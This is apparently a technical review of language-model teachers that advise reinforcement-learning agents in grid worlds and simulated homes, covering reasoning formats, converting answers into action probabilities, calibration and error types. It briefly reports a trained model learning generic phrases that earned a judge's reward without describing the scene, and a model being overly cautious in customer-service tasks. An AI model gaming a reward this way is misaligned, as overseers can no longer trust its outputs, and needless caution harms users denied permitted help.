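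The model's earlier reasoning seems to be the easiest part of the history to leave out. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), computer-use agents did not do significantly better when the history included their previous thoughts, but their prompts were longer and they ran more slowly. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which turns laboratory tasks for rodents into text, a 7-billion-parameter model tended to do better with a shorter history, though the tests were small. For a MiniGrid teacher, a line or two about where the agent last saw the door and which option it has just tried would probably supply most of what is missing.

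### Tests with and without reasoning

Zhou and colleagues do not report what happens without the summary, the reasoning or the example. The closest evidence is in *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model by reinforcement learning with five answer formats. Their tasks included FrozenLake, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, navigation through three-dimensional rooms, and robot-arm control.

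| Format during training | FrozenLake | Sokoban | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free reasoning, then action | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Scene description, reasoning, action | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning, predicted next state, action | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Description, reasoning, prediction, action | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

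The numbers are success rates. Reasoning made a very large difference in three of the four tasks and none in Sokoban. Part of the gap may come from training that went wrong, because the action-only model did worse in FrozenLake and navigation than it had before training, when it scored 0.14 and 0.24.

The format with a scene description, reasoning and an action is nearly the same as LLM4Teach's. Compared with free reasoning, requiring the description helped somewhat in navigation and made almost no difference in the two grid worlds. With the robot arm, success fell to zero and recovered only when the model also had to predict the result of its action. Each subtask's arm score is a multiple of about one eighth, which suggests only eight test episodes, so these scores are rough. There is therefore good evidence for letting the model reason, but little for requiring a separate summary in a small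 grid. A summary has even less to add in Zhou and colleagues' work, because the input is already a sentence and not an image.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for accurate descriptions and predictions, with another language model as judge. This and a change in how training assigned credit to each turn raised the average over all their tasks from 0.76 to 0.82. But the descriptions became more uniform during training, and the model sometimes learned general phrases that earned the reward without describing the particular scene.

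All of these models learned their format through training, while a teacher in LLM4Teach or SAGE only follows a prompt. *CheeseBench* tested prompts alone, but its chain-of-thought prompt scored lower than its default prompt, at 31.9 per cent against 46.7. A minimal prompt scored 35.6 per cent and a prompt with examples 29.6. The paper suggests that the examples may have led the model to imitate the sample episodes instead of adapting to new ones. These differences are weak evidence, because each version had only 15 trials per environment. The same model scored 68.0 per cent in the paper's main comparison, 21.3 points above the default prompt's score in this test, while the largest gap between the default and any other prompt was 17.1 points.

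The benefit probably depends on the kind of decision. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) switched the thinking modes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus on and off. Thinking improved their perception and planning, but significantly lowered their success at precise actions such as alignment and navigation. *ASK in the Dark* (2026) studied small language models that help an agent when it is uncertain. It added calculated features, memory and up to ten tokens of thinking to a basic prompt. The effect of a more complex prompt depended strongly on the environment.

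This is another reason to ask the teacher for an option. Choosing which key to fetch is a planning decision, while turning to face the key is closer to the precise control that got worse.

### When reasoning delays or contradicts the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed individual decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a text version of the key-and-door task. The model saw the whole 9 by 9 grid and chose up, down, left or right. The researchers cut off each stretch of reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose immediately, to find the point after which its preferred move no longer changed.

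In the median decision, the model reached that point about halfway through its response. It then wrote a median of 524 more tokens, and an average of 887, without changing its choice. A teacher that wrote the average surplus at every step would generate roughly 640 million extra tokens over LLM4Teach's 20,000 episodes with a teacher, assuming episodes last about 36 steps, the trained student's average in ColoredDoorKey.

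Cutting the reasoning short also has a drawback, because the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. Even when it gave one move a probability above 0.9, it had a 9 per cent chance of switching later. Some switches corrected a mistake and others introduced one. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, the model still answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly.

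Okcu and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch as

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

Here $\hat q$ is the model's belief about the state, estimated from its internal activity; $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$; and $g$ is the value the model appears to place on a state. $R$ is zero if the chosen action is the best one given those beliefs and values. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, so reasoning made actions more consistent with the model's beliefs and values, but a gap remained. The size of the gap is uncertain because, in new states, the estimated values correctly predicted only 45 per cent of the model's actions after reasoning.

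In the three clearest examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. The researchers picked these cases because they were failures, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

The written reasoning still strongly influences the action. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that move if its current preference had a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in about 10 per cent of cases. A wrong statement in the summary or the reasoning could therefore easily carry over into the advice.

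Other experiments measured the mismatch in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A standard formula scores each option by its past results plus a bonus for having been tried less often. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B identified the option with the highest score in 89 per cent of its written reasoning, but models often failed to act on their reasoning. In a similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026), Qwen 2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7 per cent of steps, and chose the right option in 41.6 per cent of those steps. A version trained to read research papers efficiently reached 50.3 per cent, so training can narrow the gap.

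The answer format can add to the problem. Bonetta and colleagues give an example from EZPoints in which the model had to write a probability for every action. Given a 3 and a 4, it calculated that 3 times 4 is 12 and selected the 3, but then assigned that action a probability of 0.2 and an invalid action 0.8. SAGE prompts the model for a single action instead, which avoids this failure.

In LLM4Teach and SAGE, the student learns from the recommended option or action and does not receive the teacher's reasoning. If the teacher correctly explains that only the blue key fits but then writes "pick up the red key", the student is still trained to pick up the red key.

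## Turning the model's answers into advice the agent can learn from

The student's policy assigns probabilities to movements such as "turn left", but the teacher's reply is a phrase such as "pick up the blue key". Before the student can learn from this reply, the software has to convert it into a policy that also assigns probabilities to movements.

### From options to movements

Zhou and colleagues define the teacher's policy in LLM4Teach as

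$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \sum_{k} \Pr(k \mid c(s))\, \pi_k(a \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $c(s)$ is its text description, $a$ is a low-level action and $k$ is one of the available options. Given this description, the language model chooses option $k$ with probability $\Pr(k \mid c(s))$, and the option's own policy then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_k(a \mid s)$. The sum, $\pi_T(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the teacher recommends $a$.

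The language model's part of the formula depends only on the description, while the option's part uses the full state.

In MiniGrid, each option takes one fixed action in a given state, so $\pi_k$ is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. The formula therefore adds the probabilities of all options that start with the same action. Suppose the software sends the same prompt ten times, and going for either key starts with a step forward while exploring starts with a left turn.

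| Answer | Times given | Probability | First movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the blue key | 6 | 0.6 | Forward |
| Explore | 3 | 0.3 | Left |
| Pick up the red key | 1 | 0.1 | Forward |

The teacher's policy is therefore

$$\pi_T(\text{forward}) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, \qquad \pi_T(\text{left}) = 0.3.$$

Swapping the votes for the two keys wouldn't change the advice in this state, so the advice no longer reflects the disagreement over which key to fetch. It does once the routes to the keys split. If the blue key is later off to the right, the red key is straight ahead and the votes haven't changed, the teacher gives 0.6 to turning right, 0.1 to going forward and 0.3 to turning left. The student can learn which key to prefer only in states like this one, so mistakes there matter more than mistakes on the shared part of the route.

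Mixing options can also produce indecisive advice. Suppose a room has two exit doors, one to the left and one to the right, and the answers split evenly between them, so the student's target is half left and half right. After the student turns left, a new set of answers may split evenly again, and half of the advice is now to turn back. A student that copied these probabilities exactly would waver between the doors. With the environment's reward, the student should eventually learn to stick to one door, because doing so lets it finish sooner.

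### Three ways to get the probabilities

The formula doesn't specify how to find $\Pr(k \mid c(s))$. Researchers have estimated it by sampling the model's answer repeatedly, reading its token probabilities, or asking it to state the probabilities.

| Method | Cost per state | Access needed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One full answer per sample | Text output | Noise when samples are few |
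| Token probabilities | One pass per option, or one in all if each option has a one-token label | Token probabilities | Bias towards short names; overconfidence after written reasoning |
| Written distribution | One answer, sometimes in two stages | Text output | Numbers that are malformed or contradict the reasoning |

Zhou and colleagues used repeated sampling in their experiments, though they don't report how many answers they took per state. The number matters. If the model's true probability of choosing an option is $p$, the share of $N$ independent answers that name it has a standard error of

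$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For $p = 0.6$ and ten answers, the standard error is about 0.15, so four or eight votes for the blue key would not be unusual. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. An option with a true probability of 0.1 would be missing from ten answers about 35 per cent of the time.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Prompting at every step of 20,000 episodes, at about 36 steps each, takes roughly 720,000 prompts, and sampling ten answers to each would produce 7.2 million answers. A designer could avoid many of these calls to the model by storing the answers, since a template produces the same sentence for many different states. SAGE stores the answers from Bonetta and colleagues' vision-language teacher and reuses them when an identical state comes up again.

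The samples also have to vary. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Ten answers at temperature zero would normally be identical, so the agent would still get hard advice after ten times as many queries. Some samples may not name an available action. *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) replaces these samples with random actions, which gives some probability to actions the model never suggested.

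Token probabilities avoid the sampling noise. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, use them in a system called GLAM. There the language model is the agent itself and reinforcement learning updates it, but the same calculation works for a teacher. For an action name made up of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a prompt $p$, the model's probability of writing that name is

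$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid p) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid p, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

GLAM computes this for every possible action and rescales the results so they add up to 1. There is no text to parse, because the model only scores action names from a fixed list. But each name needs its own pass through the model, and Carta and colleagues had to divide the list among several copies of the model to make training practical.

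Multiplying token probabilities penalises actions with long names. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a cooking game, where the best action, "pick up the tomato", has more tokens than "serve the dish". The same could happen with MiniGrid options. Suppose the model gives the single word "explore" a probability of 0.2, and each of the five words in "pick up the blue key" a probability of 0.7. The longer phrase gets $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so "explore" scores higher.

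Tan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of each name's probability by the number of words in the name. In this example, the scores become 0.2 and 0.7, or 22 and 78 per cent after rescaling. They also tried dividing by the number of tokens, but this overcorrects. "Chop" consists of the tokens "ch" and "op", and once the model has written "ch", the probability of "op" is 90 to 99 per cent, so the second token raises the average without adding information. With either correction, the score is no longer the model's actual probability of giving the answer.

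A simpler solution is to label each option with a single letter or digit. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) does this for survey questions and reads the probabilities of all the option letters from the first token of the reply. At temperature zero, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave a single option a probability of 1, so the researchers queried it at temperature one instead.

An error in a formula may explain one result that seems to count heavily against token probabilities. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, compared two ways of choosing actions with the same 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. Sampling an answer and matching it to an available action completed 19 per cent of pick-and-place tasks, and token probabilities completed none. The paper's formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, when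 it should apply it to their logarithms. If the only two available actions had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001, the formula would give them a 50.5 and 49.5 per cent chance of being chosen, although the first is 200 times as likely. If the code matched the formula, the token-probability method chose almost at random from as many as 50 actions.

Access to token probabilities is a more lasting problem, because many commercial models don't reveal them. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that GPT-4o provided them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 provided none. The top 20 are enough to score a short list of lettered options, but not arbitrary phrases.

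The third method needs only the model's text output. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Luu et al., 2025) describes LVLM2P, in which the teacher is a vision-language model that receives an image of the whole grid. In response to a first prompt, the model gives the positions of the agent and its target, and the direction the agent is facing. In response to a second, it gives a probability for each action. In one example, the agent faces up and the purple door is below it and to the left. The model writes 0.8 for turning left, 0.05 for turning right and 0.15 for going forward.

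These numbers don't have to match how often the model would choose each action, or even add up to 1. Bonetta and colleagues say LVLM2P is sensitive to the output format, and the EZPoints answer that gave an invalid action a probability of 0.8 is an example. When they reran LVLM2P, it did no better than an unguided student on any of six tasks. However, they didn't test the format separately, and they used a different teacher than Lee and colleagues did. An imitation method that took single actions from the same teacher also did badly on most of the tasks, so the format is probably not the only cause of LVLM2P's poor results. SAGE asks for one action because that is easier for the model to write.

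Written distributions have done better in research that uses language models to predict people's choices. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), they tended to be closer to real human responses than distributions built from repeated prompts. But survey predictions are meant to match a known distribution of human answers, while a teacher's numbers should reflect which action will work. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to assign probabilities to 300 airports as travel destinations. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated requests, but different sizes of Llama agreed on the five most likely airports less than 13 per cent of the time. Changing the model affected the results more than rewording the prompt did. Stable numbers may therefore reflect the particular model more than the situation.

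### Soft and hard advice

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the probabilities help students learn in DivergedDoorKey, the task with two exit doors. One group of students received soft advice based on repeated samples, another received soft advice based on token probabilities, and a third received hard advice. Both soft-advice groups learned faster than the hard-advice group and did not differ significantly from each other.

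This task should favour soft advice, because either door works and hard advice can include only one. How much is lost depends on how the software picks the single answer. If it always picks the most likely one, the advice leaves out the other door. If it samples a new answer each time, the advice covers both doors over many visits, and the student's average target is the same as with soft advice, though each individual target is much noisier.

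Two other experiments support this. In LavaGap, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must pass through a gap in a wall of lava, Lee and colleagues found that soft advice worked better than hard advice over three training runs. They suggest that a wrong hard answer gives the student an extreme error signal, while a wrong soft answer usually leaves some probability for the right action. Yan and colleagues found that five sampled answers guided a student better than one, which they attribute to a higher chance that the samples include the best action.

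These comparisons measure progress per training step, not per call to the teacher. If soft advice takes ten answers per state, the same number of calls could provide hard advice for ten times as many states. None of the three papers reports which works better for a fixed number of calls. This matters mainly when soft advice comes from repeated sampling, because using token probabilities or a written distribution takes little extra computation.

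### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

A teacher is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the states in which it gives an option 0.6, that option should be correct 60 per cent of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

which sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence. The definition fits a room with one useful key better than a room with two usable doors. If both doors are correct, a teacher that gives each 0.5 is not uncertain about anything, but the measure would count it as underconfident.

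Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, measured the calibration of advice in a MiniGrid task with a key and a door. Their teacher was BERT, a small language model they had trained on the correct actions for 21,500 states. It picked the right action 90 per cent of the time in its final evaluation, but the probability it gave its top action had a calibration error of 0.27. Averaging several passes with random parts of the network switched off reduced this only to 0.26. A confidence score based on entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over all the actions, had a lower error of 0.16 without the averaging and 0.15 with it.

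They used this entropy, $H$, to decide how far the agent should follow the teacher:

$$P(a) = (1 - H)\, P_{\text{teacher}}(a) + H\, P_{\text{student}}(a).$$

In one state, the version without averaging advised the agent to walk into a wall. The entropy of this advice was only 0.23, so it would get a weight of 77 per cent. In a different state, the averaged version also advised a move into a wall, but with an entropy of 0.67, which would reduce the weight to 33 per cent. All runs used the same random seed, and averaging raised the total reward over training by about 2 per cent, which is too small a difference to show that better calibration helped.

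Chat models that reason before they answer have a further problem. Let $r$ stand for one possible piece of written reasoning. The probability that the teacher chooses option $k$ is then

$$\Pr(k \mid c) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid c)\,\Pr(k \mid c, r).$$

Sampling complete answers produces new reasoning each time, so it estimates the left-hand side. Reading the token probabilities after a single piece of reasoning gives only $\Pr(k \mid c, r)$. If the model has just written that the agent needs the red key, "pick up the red key" is almost certain to follow, even if that reasoning was doubtful.

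Welch, Konuk and Smith (*The Cost of Reasoning*, 2026) observed this effect in vision-language models answering questions about images. After the models wrote out their reasoning, their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well, even on tasks where the reasoning improved accuracy. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable sign that an answer was right. This is a reason to prefer sampling when the teacher has a chain-of-thought prompt, although Zhou and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two methods. They don't state whether their model wrote out its reasoning before they read its token probabilities.

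Evidence is mixed on how well calibrated models are when they state their confidence in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning, and that the advantage grew with model size. Even so, they seldom stated a confidence below 55 per cent. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong however long they reasoned, more reasoning made them more confident in their mistakes. Calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), small models also became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy.

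Results for agents that act over many steps are less encouraging. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), smaller models are poorly calibrated about their own success unless they are trained on the outcomes of their attempts. The teachers in LLM4Teach and SAGE are not trained this way.

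Good calibration at each step wouldn't be enough to work out how often the teacher's advice leads to the exit. Suppose a task takes two decisions, and the teacher is 80 per cent confident in each and right 80 per cent of the time. Both decisions are right in 64 per cent of episodes if its mistakes are independent, but in 80 per cent if they always occur together.

Agreement between samples measures consistency, not correctness. A model that gets the colour rule wrong may recommend the red key in all ten samples, and the formula then gives the wrong option a probability of 1. LLM4Teach applies the same imitation weight in every state at a given point in training, so it cannot discount this advice without discounting the rest.

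## How the teacher's decisions go wrong

A teacher that recommends the red key in all ten samples is confidently wrong, but the agent can at least do what it recommends. Other bad advice is impossible to follow. Zhou and colleagues sort the bad decisions that language models make in these environments into three kinds:

- Incorrect decisions are executable but make the task fail, such as walking into lava.
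- Inefficient decisions are executable but unnecessary, such as exploring further after finding the right key and the door. They use up steps, so the agent may run out of time.
- Inconsistent decisions are not executable, because they break the logic of the actions or don't fit the situation. An example is picking up a second key while still holding the first.

Some notation makes the boundaries clearer. Let $A(s)$ be the set of options that the agent can carry out in state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,k)$ be the highest return it can still expect after choosing option $k$. In a state from which success is possible, option $k$ is

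$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{inconsistent if}\quad & k \notin A(s),\\
\text{incorrect if}\quad & k \in A(s) \text{ and } Q^*(s,k) = 0,\\
\text{inefficient if}\quad & k \in A(s) \text{ and } 0 < Q^*(s,k) < \max_{j} Q^*(s,j).
\end{aligned}
$$

Software can catch an inconsistent decision before the agent moves using only $A(s)$, which a simulator can often supply. Catching an incorrect or inefficient decision requires $Q^*$, but a designer who had $Q^*$ could use it to choose the best option directly and would not need a teacher.

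Advice to fetch the red key could fall into two of these categories. If the teacher gives it once, it is inefficient, because the agent can still put the red key down and get the blue one. If the teacher repeats it until time runs out, the teacher's policy as a whole is incorrect.

Whether a decision is inconsistent depends on how the options are coded. In LLM4Teach's MiniGrid experiments, the "pick up" option first drops whatever the agent is holding, so advice to pick up a second key would work. The same advice would fail in ALFWorld, where the agent has one hand and has to empty it first.

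*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for simulated homes, sorts non-executable decisions into finer categories. The model may name an action or object that does not exist, choose an object that does not allow the action, or skip a step that the action requires. The benchmark also has a category for redundant steps, such as opening a fridge that is already open.

Inefficiency is harder to measure without $Q^*$, so researchers count behaviors that indicate it. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) classes an ALFWorld episode as looping if the agent repeats an action at least five times in a row, or if a single action makes up half of all steps. It classes eight or more unnecessary return visits as redundant exploration.

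### Deaths and time-outs in MiniGrid

Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each kind of error occurred, but we can estimate how the failed episodes ended from the average return and episode length they give for the teacher alone, with ChatGLM-turbo (2023). Agents trained without a teacher nearly always failed, and they averaged 144 to 150 steps in three of the tasks and 60 in DivergedDoorKey, so the step limits were probably 150 and 60. With those limits, MiniGrid's reward formula gives the average length of the successful episodes, and the overall average then gives that of the failed ones.

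| Task | Success rate | Average steps, all episodes | Estimated steps, successes | Estimated steps, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoorKey | 100% | 22 | 22 | – |
| LavaDoorKey | 54.6% | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| ColoredDoorKey | 46.8% | 91 | 24 | 150 |
| DivergedDoorKey | 37.2% | 50 | 33 | 60 |

Failures in LavaDoorKey came after about ten steps, so the agent almost certainly died in the lava. When it failed in ColoredDoorKey and DivergedDoorKey, it ran out of time. When the teacher acting alone succeeded in ColoredDoorKey, it was about as fast as in the easiest task, which suggests that it either went for the right key early or never recovered from going for the wrong one.

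The language model's decisions may not have caused the lava deaths. None of the five options it chose from is an instruction to step into lava, so unless the model named the lava as a destination, the movements within an option must have taken the agent there. Zhou and colleagues built the options for SimpleDoorKey, which has no lava, and they mention that transferring them to the other tasks may be difficult. The model could therefore have made a sensible choice, such as "go to the key", and a badly adapted option could have moved the agent into the lava.

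The Habitat results also suggest that skills cause some of the failures. The paper reports that the language model, Vicuna-7b (2023), made few mistakes in choosing between "navigate" and "pick", yet the teacher alone completed only 62 per cent of episodes. Most of the failures probably occurred during driving and grasping.

### Tracing an error to its cause

The wrong instruction "Pick up the red key" could have several causes. A parser might leave out the door's colour, a vision-language model might misread it, or the prompt might not mention that the key's colour must match the door's. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the description lists both keys and the blue door, so the model had the facts it needed but either lacked the rule or did not apply it.

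Supplying the missing knowledge can make a large difference. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) tested models on crafting Minecraft items by placing ingredients in the correct slots of a grid. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) completed 26 per cent of tasks when it had to rely on its own knowledge of the recipes and 67 per cent when it could look them up. Models also lack needed knowledge in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In tests of *ReflexGrad* (2025), a method for recovering from mistakes during an episode, Qwen-3-8B failed 33 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 21 of these failures, the agent did not know which appliance to use for a command, such as the microwave for heating.

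Models mostly follow an unusual rule if the prompt states it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested this with cooking games whose stated rules differed from the usual ones. Qwen3.8-27B followed the stated rules in 96.3 per cent of situations and Gemma-4-31B in 90.3 per cent.

Discovering an unstated rule is much harder. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five frontier models explore 43 small grid worlds without instructions, then tested what they had learned. The people did substantially better, which Warrier and colleagues attribute to how people explored and revised their beliefs. LLM4Teach's teacher cannot learn rules by exploring, because it never sees the results of its advice.

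The environment's feedback can also leave out information. In an ALFWorld episode from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the task is to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The agent picks up a hand towel, which fills its only hand. It then tries to clean the towel and to take a bar of soap, and each time the environment replies "Nothing happens." The agent gets the same message whether its hand is full or the object cannot be used, so it cannot tell which problem to fix.

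SAGE's failures on FrozenLake come from misreading the image. Bonetta and colleagues give two examples. In one, the vision-language model misjudges where the holes are relative to the agent, placing them below, left and right, and moves up as the only safe direction. In the other, it describes a hole to the right and safe ground below, then steps down into the only hole nearby. Both moves would be sensible if the model had read the map correctly. Checking whether a move is available would not prevent these errors, because all four moves are always available. Bonetta and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way the model processes images, or that its training data included few pixel-art grids. Their main teacher, Qwen3.5-27B (2026), had an average return of only 0.117 out of 1 on FrozenLake when acting alone.

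Dagan and colleagues saw a similar weakness in Minecraft. Gemma 3 27B (2025) completed 12 per cent of tasks when the inventory was given as text and none when it was given as an image. Models like this could describe an item's rough position, such as "bottom left", but could not match it to the exact slot.

A model can read the map correctly and still misunderstand what its actions do. On FrozenLake, where the actions are directions on the picture (left, down, right and up), Gemma 3-27B often suggested sensible moves that brought the agent closer to the goal, though it did not finish the task. It made little progress in MiniGrid, where the actions are relative to the agent and the model struggled with them. If the agent is facing down and the key is on the right-hand side of the picture, the agent has to turn *left* and then move forward. A model that treats "turn right" as "go right" will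 send it the wrong way. The prompt explained facing and turning, but that was not enough for Gemma. Qwen3.5-27B did better with the same prompts, averaging a return of 0.310 in the Fetch task.

Li and colleagues removed the record of earlier steps from their prompts, leaving only the goal and the current observation. In situations from ALFWorld, a simulated household, that depended on something the agent had seen earlier, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 22.6 per cent. In BabyAI's grid worlds it rose slightly, from 75.5 to 79.9 per cent, because the current view usually contains enough to choose the next step. Leaving out earlier steps, as LLM4Teach and SAGE do, is therefore probably a minor problem in a MiniGrid room, but a serious one when the agent has to remember which cupboards it has searched.

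### Misread facts and wrong choices in 2026 models

The most detailed recent error rates also come from Li and colleagues. They took 19,663 situations from simulated homes, grid worlds, text games, customer service and other settings, and asked each model to pick the next action from a list of all available actions. They also asked factual questions about each situation, such as what the agent was holding and whether its last action had worked. Their answers distinguish models that misread the situation from models that read it correctly but still chose badly.

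| Model (tested in 2026) | Right action | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 23.9% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 16.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 15.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.4% | 9.9% | 1.7% |

In the table, stronger models make far fewer mistakes after misreading a fact, but their wrong choices after a correct reading fall more slowly. The table doesn't isolate the effect of a newer generation, because the models also differ in size and only one of the four, GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoned before answering.

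GPT-6.1 Sol performs better in simulated homes than it does overall. It chose correctly in 95.3 per cent of a separate set of 644 ALFWorld situations. Its overall score is lower because it was often too cautious in customer service.

Li and colleagues used the simulators to work out where each action counted as wrong would lead. Of those that GPT-6.1 Sol chose after reading every fact correctly, 34 per cent in ALFWorld and 64 per cent in BabyAI were as good as the best action. None of its errors in BabyAI followed a misread fact.

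A model's wrong decisions can also come from misreading the situation. Li and colleagues wrote artificial situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action, much as the colours of the key and door do in MiniGrid. GPT-6.1 Sol made 86 errors in 1,200 situations, and in 60 of them it had misread at least one of the four facts. When it received the facts in a short list, it made no errors. Most of the faster models, by contrast, identified the facts correctly but acted on the wrong one.

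In ALFWorld, some models struggle to choose what to do next even with information on where everything is. JEV, a commercial model that scores the available actions without written reasoning, chose correctly in 71.6 per cent of the 644 situations. Adding the relevant facts to the prompt raised this by 5.3 percentage points, but stating the next subgoal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance, raised it by 16.3. GPT-6.1 Sol gained less than one point from being told the subgoal. LLM4Teach's options are much like these subgoals, so its teacher has to make the kind of decision JEV was worst at.

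How much harm a wrong choice does depends on the environment. If every mistake made success impossible, an agent that was right 95.3 per cent of the time would complete only about 62 per cent of ten-decision tasks. In ALFWorld, however, almost no wrong choices by the 14 most competent fast models made success impossible, and 86 to 90 per cent added at most one step. In BabyAI, only 42 to 56 per cent did so little harm. In the cooking games, 20 per cent of the errors that followed a misread fact were unrecoverable, compared with 6 per cent of those that followed correct reading. By Zhou and colleagues' classification, most wrong choices in ALFWorld are therefore inefficient, while the cooking games also produce a fair number of incorrect ones.

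Asking a different model might not help much, because models tend to fail in the same situations. In 141 situations, all 14 fast models read every fact correctly but still chose wrongly. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in only 40 per cent of those situations.

### Non-executable answers and failed episodes

Li and colleagues' test provides little evidence about inconsistent decisions, because every listed action was available. But it does show that a strong model rarely garbles its answer. The software failed to parse only 322 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 174,513 answers, or about 0.2 per cent.

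Models that write their own commands have more trouble. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tried Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on ALFWorld with ReAct, a prompt format that alternates reasoning and actions. Both wrote commands that the environment didn't recognise and got stuck repeating invalid actions, so the paper reports no ReAct scores for them. With the paper's own planning method, Gemini-2.5-Flash completed at least 90 per cent of tasks in each of the first two ALFWorld categories, so it could evidently do the tasks. Formatting also causes many failures in *ROSE* (2026), which tests whether models can click on the right cells of an image. For two Claude models, invalid answers made up 57 and 55 per cent of failed clicks.

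Two papers break down failed ALFWorld episodes. *SkillDAG* (2026) uses a graph of skills to help an agent choose what to do, and *SkillFM* (2026) generates skills for the agent. The table also includes the earlier *ReflexGrad* results for comparison.

| System and model | Failed episodes | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| *ReflexGrad*, Qwen-3-8B (2025) | 33 of 134 | Did not know which appliance to use (21) |
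| *SkillDAG*, MiniMax-M2.7 (2026) | 46 of 140 | Repeated actions that had no effect (32) |
| *SkillFM*, agent with generated skills (2026) | 46 of 274 | Never picked up the right kind of object (39) |

In the MiniMax-M2.7 episodes, the agent's most common error was trying to use an object in another location without first going there. In *SkillFM*, the environment rejected at least one action in 21 of the 46 failed episodes. Like other agents, *SkillFM*'s confused similar objects, mistaking a mug for a cup or a hand towel for a cloth. Inconsistent decisions were thus still common in failed episodes in 2026, but these counts exclude successful episodes, so they do not measure how common such decisions are overall.

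In the lockbox experiments of *Probing an Embodied LLM*, success fell as the share of trials with repeated action sequences rose (correlation −0.69).

Training on the environment removes most invalid actions. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), two agents trained with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld nearly always met the requirements for their actions. But such agents can succeed while paying little attention to their surroundings. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that searches a home in a fixed order and checks each stop only for the target object. It solved all 134 of ALFWorld's unseen games. The script did not need the observation, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is an admissible action only when the bowl is there.

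Chen and Chen then tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning. It solved 91.8 per cent of the unseen games normally and 74.6 per cent with every observation blanked out. When they made some actions fail silently, the model repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases and otherwise carried on as if the action had worked. SAGE's ALFWorld prompt also lists the admissible actions, so a correct suggestion from its teacher does not prove that the teacher understood the image.

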